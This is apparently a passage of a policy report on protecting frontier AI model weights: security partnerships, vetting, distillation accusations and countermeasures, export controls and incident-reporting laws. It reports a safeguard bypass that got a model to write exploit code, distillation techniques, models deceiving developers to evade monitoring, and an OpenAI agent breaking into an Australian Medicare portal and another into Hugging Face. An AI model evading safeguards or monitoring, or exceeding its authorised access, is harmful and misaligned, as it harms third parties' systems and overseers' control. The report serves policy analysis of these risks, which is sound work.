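The United States offers developers help and lets them refuse it. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, formally the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), tells the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, and were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

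- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which government specialists attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

Companies would struggle to buy most of this help. An intelligence agency may be the only one to know that a foreign service has recruited someone in a developer's supply chain, and commercial testers do not have the NSA's tools. AI companies also want the help. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* notes that they have asked the president to confront industrial espionage and make it easier for them to work with the national security agencies.

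On the seven-line test, section 4(c) improves on all five items compared earlier by setting a deadline. It also names the responsible officials and the asset. But the list of measures begins with "may include", so a single agreement to share intelligence with one company would arguably satisfy it. The section has no budget of its own and doesn't require anyone to announce the results.

Section 4(b) called for a related plan, due in early September, to give the security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include advanced AI facilities with high security requirements. These would be for the government's own work, though developers might learn from how the agencies build them.

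Some experts want security to be compulsory. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) compares the developers to private nuclear facilities and argues that disclosure rules are nowhere near enough.

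RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, and found that a system of standards needs capable leadership, requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The American partnerships provide only the leadership. Europe has all four, at least in part, but the Commission has no intelligence service that could warn a company about a spy on its staff. A government that wanted to protect weights from other states would need to combine the American and European approaches.

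### Vetting the people with access

Foreign governments try to get people inside technology companies. Gekker and colleagues mention North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. An ordinary employer's background check covers criminal records and previous jobs, but it would probably miss a gambling debt that makes someone easy to bribe, or a relative abroad whom a foreign intelligence service could threaten.

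Government security clearances go much further. Investigators may look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes use a lie detector. AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, and many good candidates would reject a job that required this. Others would wait months for an answer. Investigators might also treat a foreign birthplace as suspicious in itself, and the country would then lose some of the people its AI industry relies on.

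Gekker and colleagues describe a lighter check that would use only selected parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance. They also recommend repeating checks when someone's access changes, because a person who was trustworthy when hired may later run into debt.

The number of people who need vetting depends on how a company's systems give access to the weights. Suppose 600 researchers at a company can copy the weights. If the company gives them an interface that lets them experiment without seeing the file, perhaps only 40 engineers will still need direct access. Strict checks are much easier to justify for 40 people than for 600, and the smaller group is also easier to watch. A government should therefore ask companies to reduce access first, then vet the people who still have it.

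This solution works less well for know-how, because researchers have to understand the techniques they use. A company that wanted the highest protection for its techniques would have to vet far more people and restrict whom they talk to and where they travel.

### The programme to reach SL5

No existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, according to Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report. He proposes a national programme to change that, covering software, hardware, staff, facilities and support from the security agencies. For example, the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically, and the Commerce Department would trace AI hardware through its supply chain. Every three months, teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using real attack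 methods, including physical intrusion and secret software flaws.

The most expensive part is a data centre built to SL5. Nevo suggests that the government first study whether such a centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that can run models but not train them, and finally build a full-scale centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centre and run it with private partners, much as it does with the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons.

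Companies have little reason to pay for SL5 themselves, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Companies should still pay for SL2 and SL3, which keep criminals and competitors away from their most valuable property.

Gekker and colleagues, including Nevo as a senior author, expect SL5 to take at least five years. That is longer than a presidential term, so the programme could easily lose its funding partway through. RAND also has an institutional interest, because it convenes a group that is writing the detailed requirements for SL5.

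*After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes starting more cautiously, with a small pilot that would run models under advanced security measures to find out whether the approach is feasible and what it costs. The pilot would resemble Nevo's prototypes but without a commitment to the full programme. This seems the right place to start, because "tens of billions" is too vague an estimate for a legislature to approve.

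### Deterrence and the expert ranking

Governments can also try to deter theft by threatening to punish it. A national deterrence strategy came first when Gekker and colleagues asked experts which measures matter most for AI security. The team invited 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score proposals for importance at a workshop. Seven others estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted existing projects. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the team multiplied effort by one more than the number of existing projects, then divided importance by the result.

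| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
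| Government background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Deterrence's first place depends on how the team converted the scores. The experts used a scale from 1 to 5, which the team turned into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. Based on the published averages and spreads, nine people appear to have scored deterrence, with four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. Twelve appear to have scored intelligence sharing, with five 5s, six 4s and one 3. On the original scale, deterrence would average 4.0 and intelligence sharing 4.3, so the order would reverse. The experts were also more divided about deterrence.

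Several authors disclose financial interests in the results. Three work for Irregular, two of them as co-founders with shares, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND asked outside reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The interests are unlikely to explain the high scores for deterrence and intelligence sharing, which are jobs for governments. The scores for audits and for specifications for expert attack tests, which rank second and third in cost-effectiveness, warrant more caution because Irregular sells both services.

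A deterrence strategy would have a secret part to guide officials after a theft and a short public statement warning other governments to expect consequences such as sanctions. It needs no new technology and targets the attackers whom technical defences are least able to stop. SL5 is at least five years away, and a credible threat could be useful until then.

But a threat only works if the victim notices the theft and can tell who did it, and noticing is far from certain when a file is copied. Gekker and colleagues think the US government usually identifies the attacker in major cyber operations but has more trouble proving it in public. A country already under heavy sanctions has less to lose, and spies could use a public list of protected models to choose targets. Small countries can make few credible threats alone and would have to act with allies. Deterrence can therefore supplement protection,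 but it does not justify delaying it.

### Objections to the strongest protection

Security measures can slow research. Nevo replies that under his programme the government would develop the tools now, and companies would install them only if their models became important enough. This answers the objection to developing the tools but not to using them, because researchers will lose time every day once their company moves its work into a sealed building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for know-how to change how a company operates, with separate facilities and limits on travel and communication. Protecting weights should be less of a burden, because a company can secure one file without stopping its researchers from talking to each other.

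The cost of the lower security levels is easier to justify than the cost of SL5. Keeping fewer copies of the weights, removing unnecessary access and limiting outgoing traffic are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Spending tens of billions of dollars on an SL5 data centre is justified only if future models prove valuable or dangerous enough. If progress stalls, or if the best models become freely available, much of the money will have been wasted.

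Government help can also turn into government control. Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models kept both offline worldwide for 18 days in June, as Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). A company whose models run in a government-owned data centre would find it even harder to resist such an order. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations.

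Keeping the partnerships voluntary helps, but NSPM-11 doesn't specify what the agencies may do with what they learn about a company's weaknesses. A written agreement could restrict the agencies to using this information for defence and bar them from passing it to officials who decide on export controls or contracts. An independent body, such as a court or a legislative committee, would need to be able to check compliance. Without such limits, a careful company might reasonably accept warnings about foreign spies but refuse the joint exercises.

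Another objection is that theft matters little if rivals will soon publish similar weights. IAPS's paper estimates that China is seven to eight months behind the United States, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* estimates seven to ten months. If Chinese developers release an equally good open-weight model eight months after a US model, protecting the US model's weights has preserved its lead for only eight months.

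Eight months can still be valuable. When a model is unusually good at hacking, its developer can use the time to help banks and power companies fix the flaws the model finds. Developers also keep releasing new models, so a thief who steals each one stays level with the leader instead of eight months behind. The objection does show that protection should end at some point. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model after its developer has published the weights. Anyone who runs a published model still has to protect their copy from tampering, but not from theft.

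These replies justify strong protection for the newest closed models, and SL3 as soon as a developer can reach it. They are less convincing as reasons to build full-scale SL5 facilities now. Preparing for SL5 is easier to justify, because a government that waits until a model clearly needs it will be at least five years late.

### What countries without frontier developers can do

A country may host the weights of frontier models even if no local company trains them, because developers serve customers from data centres around the world. A thief will look for the data centre with the weakest protection. A country that wants to attract these data centres could require their operators to meet a stated security level, with guards, checks for unauthorised devices and records of everyone who enters the rooms where the weights are. Its government also needs to know which agency a foreign developer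 should call after a break-in.

Most other models need less protection. A hospital that adapts a model to read scans does not have to defend it against foreign intelligence agencies, so SL1 or SL2 is usually enough. The model's weights may still contain traces of patients' records, which gives the hospital a reason to guard the weights that RAND's levels don't take into account.

A national strategy could cover the protection of weights in a short item that requires every developer above a given size to name the attackers it is prepared for, sets a deadline for the cyber agency to offer help, and funds testing. The size threshold should be easy to revise, because a frontier model may become ordinary and freely available within two years.

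## Limiting copying through model outputs and controlling exports

A developer can secure its model's weights, but it still has to give the model's answers to paying customers. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a copier uses another model's answers to train a model it already has. The copier picks an area where the other model is better, such as coding, sends that model many prompts and saves the answers. After discarding the bad ones, the copier fine-tunes its own model to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. If this works, the copier's model also gets better at similar tasks it was not trained on.

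The copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, then use the grades for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how copiers prompted its model Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer.

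Someone who copies a model through its outputs gets its behaviour in the areas they asked about, but not its weights, architecture or original training data. They also need a capable model to start from and chips to train it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accepts that copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. Safeguards probably don't carry over well, since someone collecting coding answers has little reason to collect refusals to help with weapons. Anthropic considers it unlikely that copies keep the safeguards, but offers no test results.

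A single request rarely shows that someone is trying to copy a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any bank might send such a prompt, but the company became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Volume alone is weak evidence of copying, however, because a researcher running a benchmark also sends thousands of similar prompts.

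### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
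| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, or about seven a day if spread over three months, which is fewer than many office workers send.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models quickly, so the metadata is the stronger evidence, though outsiders cannot check it.

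The US government adopted the accusation on 23 April, when Kratsios issued a memorandum blaming foreign entities "principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

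NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official account in September, in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). The agencies accused three more companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, bringing the total to six. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

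The last claim is the weakest. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies found distillation useful but not how much their progress depends on it. In the spring, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* had noted that the public record did not establish how central distillation was to any one company, and the agencies' lists of models don't establish it either.

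The lists also contain oddities. According to them, DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been released by then. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a false account. These problems don't disprove the campaigns, which several American developers have reported independently. But they are a reason to want better evidence that much of China's apparent progress rests on American models, a claim the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accepted in a joint report in November.

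China's commerce ministry rejected the September allegations as groundless. In the state news agency's report, *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. A commentary from Fudan University describes the issue as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open-source models. The ministry's defence of distillation as a technique is a fair point, but it doesn't address the allegation that companies used false accounts.

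### What the countermeasures cost honest users

| Measure | How a copier may get round it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Resellers and borrowed accounts | Delay, less privacy, exclusion of people without the right documents |
| Rate limits | More accounts | Slower work for heavy users |
| Detection | Mixing in ordinary requests | False alarms and closer monitoring |
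| Altered answers | Comparing answers from several accounts | Worse answers, perhaps without a warning |
| Sharing account data between firms | New identities | A mistaken ban may follow someone to other providers |
| Sanctions | Affiliates and intermediaries | Checks on customers; trouble for products built on Chinese models |

Rate limits do little by themselves to prevent copying. If each account were limited to 50 exchanges a day, 24,000 accounts could still collect 16 million exchanges in two weeks. Identity checks help by making accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most. Many honest users of these programmes, however, have little money or time for paperwork.

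Because most users are honest, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 copiers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. A flag should therefore lead to a further check rather than an automatic ban.

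The three US agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. This makes the stolen data less useful, but a hospital that the detector wrongly flagged would receive worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 in June with limits that users couldn't see, and apologised after researchers objected that these could distort their evaluations. According to the launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the hidden limits were for requests for help in developing frontier models, and users could see the measures against distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) instead describes the hidden limits as protection against distillation.

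Visible safeguards have drawbacks too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of tasks to an older model when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated it. That figure covers safeguards of every kind, so the share due to safeguards against distillation must be smaller. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes how, in October, Anthropic also restricted users from changing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. The restriction also takes a convenient tool away from software developers who edit that history for ordinary reasons.

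Copiers spread their requests across several providers, so the providers would detect more copying if they pooled their data. Some share data through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what they share. The Just Security article proposes that the competition authorities issue a statement like their 2014 one on sharing cybersecurity information, and that Congress then add a legal safe harbour. The author's organisation has lobbied for such guidance, but issuing it would take few resources. The guidance should cover technical signs of fraud and exclude prices and business plans. It should also give customers a way to appeal, since one provider's mistake could otherwise cut a customer off from every provider.

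Sanctions are meant to make copying expensive for the companies that do it. A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction attacks, require a public list, and let the president block the attackers' property. Commerce officials would decide whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts what foreign companies may receive from the United States. American cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face hard legal questions. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List for distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government connect its policies on distillation and advanced chips, which is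 sensible because copiers need chips as well as model outputs.

Account checks cannot stop a company from buying conversations that other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this practice as hard to prevent, and the House committee found in its report that American firms help to supply data for Chinese models. Rules on who may resell conversations would limit this practice more than another login check would.

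### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Anthropic calls the campaigns "illicit", citing its terms of service and its ban on use from China. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Its objection is therefore to copying someone else's model without permission.

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether distillation violates American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. A claim for breach of contract is simpler, because the copier agreed to terms and broke them. But a judgment is worth little if the copier is abroad and used a false name.

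The developers' behaviour weakens the moral case against copying. They trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and Johnson notes that ownership of the data in AI systems is fraught. Someone whose books ended up in a training set may have little sympathy for a developer who complains that others are learning from its outputs. One difference is that the copiers created false identities to get access, which is wrong whatever courts decide about training data.

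"Theft" is too strong a word for distillation in general. A company that uses false accounts to collect outputs has broken a contract and may have committed fraud, but one that trains on outputs it obtained openly, under terms that allow this, is competing. A national strategy could make the same distinction by targeting false identities and the evasion of bans. A ban on distillation itself would hurt local start-ups that use it to shrink large models to run on cheaper computers.

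### The rule on exporting weights

Governments can also restrict where developers may send model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the category covered models trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

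The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and said that it "stifled American innovation". The rule also capped chip exports to many countries, so the withdrawal does not show that the administration objected to controlling model weights. But the withdrawal left the United States without a published control category for weights. The rule's effect on theft or competition is unknown because nobody had to follow it.

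The rule would have changed little for most foreign customers. Tech Policy Press points out that leading American models usually run on servers in the United States, so customers abroad can use them without the weights being exported. A licence would have mattered mainly to developers that wanted to place weights in foreign data centres, and to the countries hoping to host them. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training also misses distilled models, which may nearly match the original in some areas with far less computing.

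The proposals since then mostly address who may use or copy a model. The House bill on model theft targets those who copy models. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security risks of advanced models. It would have legal powers for emergencies and a path towards mutual recognition with allies.

### The 18 days in June 2026

The government's one attempt to apply export controls to particular models used an individual order instead of a general rule. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic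 to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all users. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

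Anthropic said that weaker public models could find the same flaws. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Neither account is independent, and the government has not published the evidence needed to judge whether the order was justified.

The legal basis was unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with it. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from any country. Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export, although users never see its weights or code.

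Distillation could help the government's case. Commerce might argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing the technology if they can rebuild part of the model by questioning it. The essay counters that, under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

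The 18 days run from the order to the end of the controls on 30 June. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, before any foreign partners, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter now blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

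For other countries, the immediate damage was probably small. The models had been out for three days, so few organisations can have depended on them, and older models still worked. The order is more worrying as a precedent. Being an American ally would not have helped. A ministry in Paris, for example, would have lost its model shortly before midnight on a Friday, with no notice and nobody in its own government to appeal to. Eight days earlier, Canada's strategy had warned about foreign platforms that another government could restrict.

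A country can prepare for this as it would for a power cut. Each critical service that uses a hosted model should have a tested substitute, preferably from a supplier in another country, and staff should know how to work for a few days with neither the model nor the substitute. A second American supplier protects against an order aimed at one company, but not against a broader order.

### Whether openness helps security

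An open-weight model on a ministry's own servers is another possible substitute. Neither the developer nor its government can switch it off. The ministry also doesn't have to send citizens' records to an outside company. Lohn reports that even major American companies use Chinese open models for this reason.

Published weights also let independent researchers study a model, test it against attacks and build defences without its developer's permission. Nobody has to spend billions guarding weights that are already public. These are strong arguments for countries without a frontier developer, especially for everyday uses that don't need the most capable model.

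The opposing arguments are mostly about control. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and an export licence cannot recall those copies. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and users can remove the safeguards. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. The chips needed to run a large model are an obvious candidate. But an American rule on weights would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own, and Lohn testified that Chinese companies now lead among open models.

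Openness also makes a model easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy, because inspection can still miss a backdoor. Lohn cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. A buyer who tested only ordinary requests would have missed this, though the finding doesn't show that anyone intended it.

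In their foreword to the November report, the House committee chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing. Network equipment usually needs its manufacturer's updates, whereas a downloaded model can run with no connection to its developer. A model may also be easier to replace if the buyer has kept the surrounding software independent of any one model. The report recommends, among other measures, building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are already running.

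The security case for openness is strongest for models that are no more dangerous than those already public. Publishing a model that is much better at hacking than anything available would give it to attackers and defenders on the same day. A government could therefore support open-weight models in general and still ask developers to delay the release of an unusually dangerous one. It would have to decide before publication, because it cannot correct a mistaken release, and it would have to set a fixed time limit and publish its reasons.

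## Reporting incidents and checking that the measures work

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so a government usually learns of the theft only if the developer notices it and tells someone. An intelligence agency may discover that a foreign service has stolen a model, or the thief may post the weights online, but governments cannot rely on either. Some legislatures have therefore begun to require developers to report incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act also has reporting rules.

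### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it puts lives at imminent risk, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

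- someone accesses, alters or copies the weights without permission, and a death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true, for example because a model's unsupervised cyberattack helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

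If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. The billion-dollar threshold would not change this, because it covers damage from what a model does, not the value of the stolen weights.

Legislators chose this limit. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they amended the bill to narrow some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Yet they kept the duty to report a deceptive model before it has hurt anyone. Stolen weights seem to warrant an early warning at least as much, since the harm may come months later and in another country.

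New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident. The amended text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed this version on 27 March 2026. An early draft in the New York State Senate was broader, covering theft of weights, unauthorised access and accidental release if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a developer would probably have had to report a theft by a hostile state even if no harm had occurred yet.

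Poisoning fits the American laws even less well. Someone who plants documents on the web never touches the weights file, so a lawyer could argue that nobody "modified" the weights. Neither state law would require a report if a poisoned model in a hospital missed a tumour and the patient died, because a model for reading scans is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. Serious incidents also include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A poisoned recruitment model that began to reject women would count, but one with an untriggered backdoor would not. Article 73 will have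 little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed requirements for the listed high-risk uses start to apply.

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and explicitly includes copying weights out of a company as such a breach.

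| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, systemic-risk models (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, by type |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness | Awareness |
| Stolen weights, nobody harmed | No report | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Poisoned model, nobody harmed | No report | No report | No report | Arguable |

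The last entry is debatable because it depends on how the training data was poisoned. An intruder who edits the data has breached the developer's systems, but a developer that collects a poisoned web page has arguably suffered no breach.

The public will see little of what companies report. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish yearly summaries without names, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. The first Californian summary could show no stolen model weights even if a theft had occurred, because it would not include a theft that hurt nobody.

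### The Medicare portal timeline

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The case belongs to AI safety rather than AI security, because an AI system did the damage and was not itself attacked. But it is unusually well documented, and a report of a stolen model would have to go through the same channels. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

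The agent was running inside OpenAI without the safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It got the portal's server to run commands without a password, then read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister calls the impact relatively minor and adds that the system was not compromised "in any way". Calling the impact relatively minor is fair, but the claim that the system was not compromised is hard to reconcile with the fact that its server ran an outsider's commands.

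| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
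| 23 September | The prime minister announces it |

Suppose that each reporting rule had covered the incident and that the time allowed for reporting had started on 12 August. If OpenAI's staff knew about the incident before then, the deadlines would have been earlier.

| Rule | Report due | OpenAI's email | Did the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days late | No: not yet in force, and nobody harmed |
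| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 days late | Arguable |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late | No: nobody harmed |
| EU high-risk systems, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late | Probably not |

SB 53 was already in force and OpenAI is a Californian company, but the breach fell outside the law's definition of an incident. Even a reportable incident would have gone to a Californian office, which may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list, and the law does not require a developer to warn the organisation whose system its model broke into. The European entry is arguable. The code covers cyberattacks that involve a model, but the act concerns models on the European market, and this was an internal agent.

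Most of the delay came before any of these reporting periods would have begun. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 had passed by 12 August. Even under the 72-hour rule, the report would have come eight weeks after the breach. This was not the only late discovery. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice another agent's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

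A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident is hardest on developers that monitor their systems well, and it gives careless ones a reason not to look. Legislators could also require developers to check for incidents. If the law had required developers to review their agents' outside connections within a week and report problems within 72 hours, Australia would have received a report by about 29 June.

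The government lost time too. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and didn't reach the prime minister's office until the ninth day. The AI Safety Institute was also among the last to hear, although *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the government set it up to monitor, test and share information on AI risks. A reporting law therefore needs a staffed contact address and a list of whom its staff must notify the same day.

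On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such incidents. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, so the Bot Mutiny headline overstates the decision by presenting such reports as required. The recommendation's examples are misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, so a drafter who wants to cover stolen or poisoned models will have to add them.

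### Channels for sharing warnings

Reporting an attack to a regulator does little to protect other companies that the same attacker may target next. The US AI Action Plan proposes an information-sharing centre to warn them. American industries have run such centres since the late 1990s, when a presidential directive encouraged them, and banks opened theirs in 1999. When a member reports an attack, the centre can remove the member's name before warning the others.

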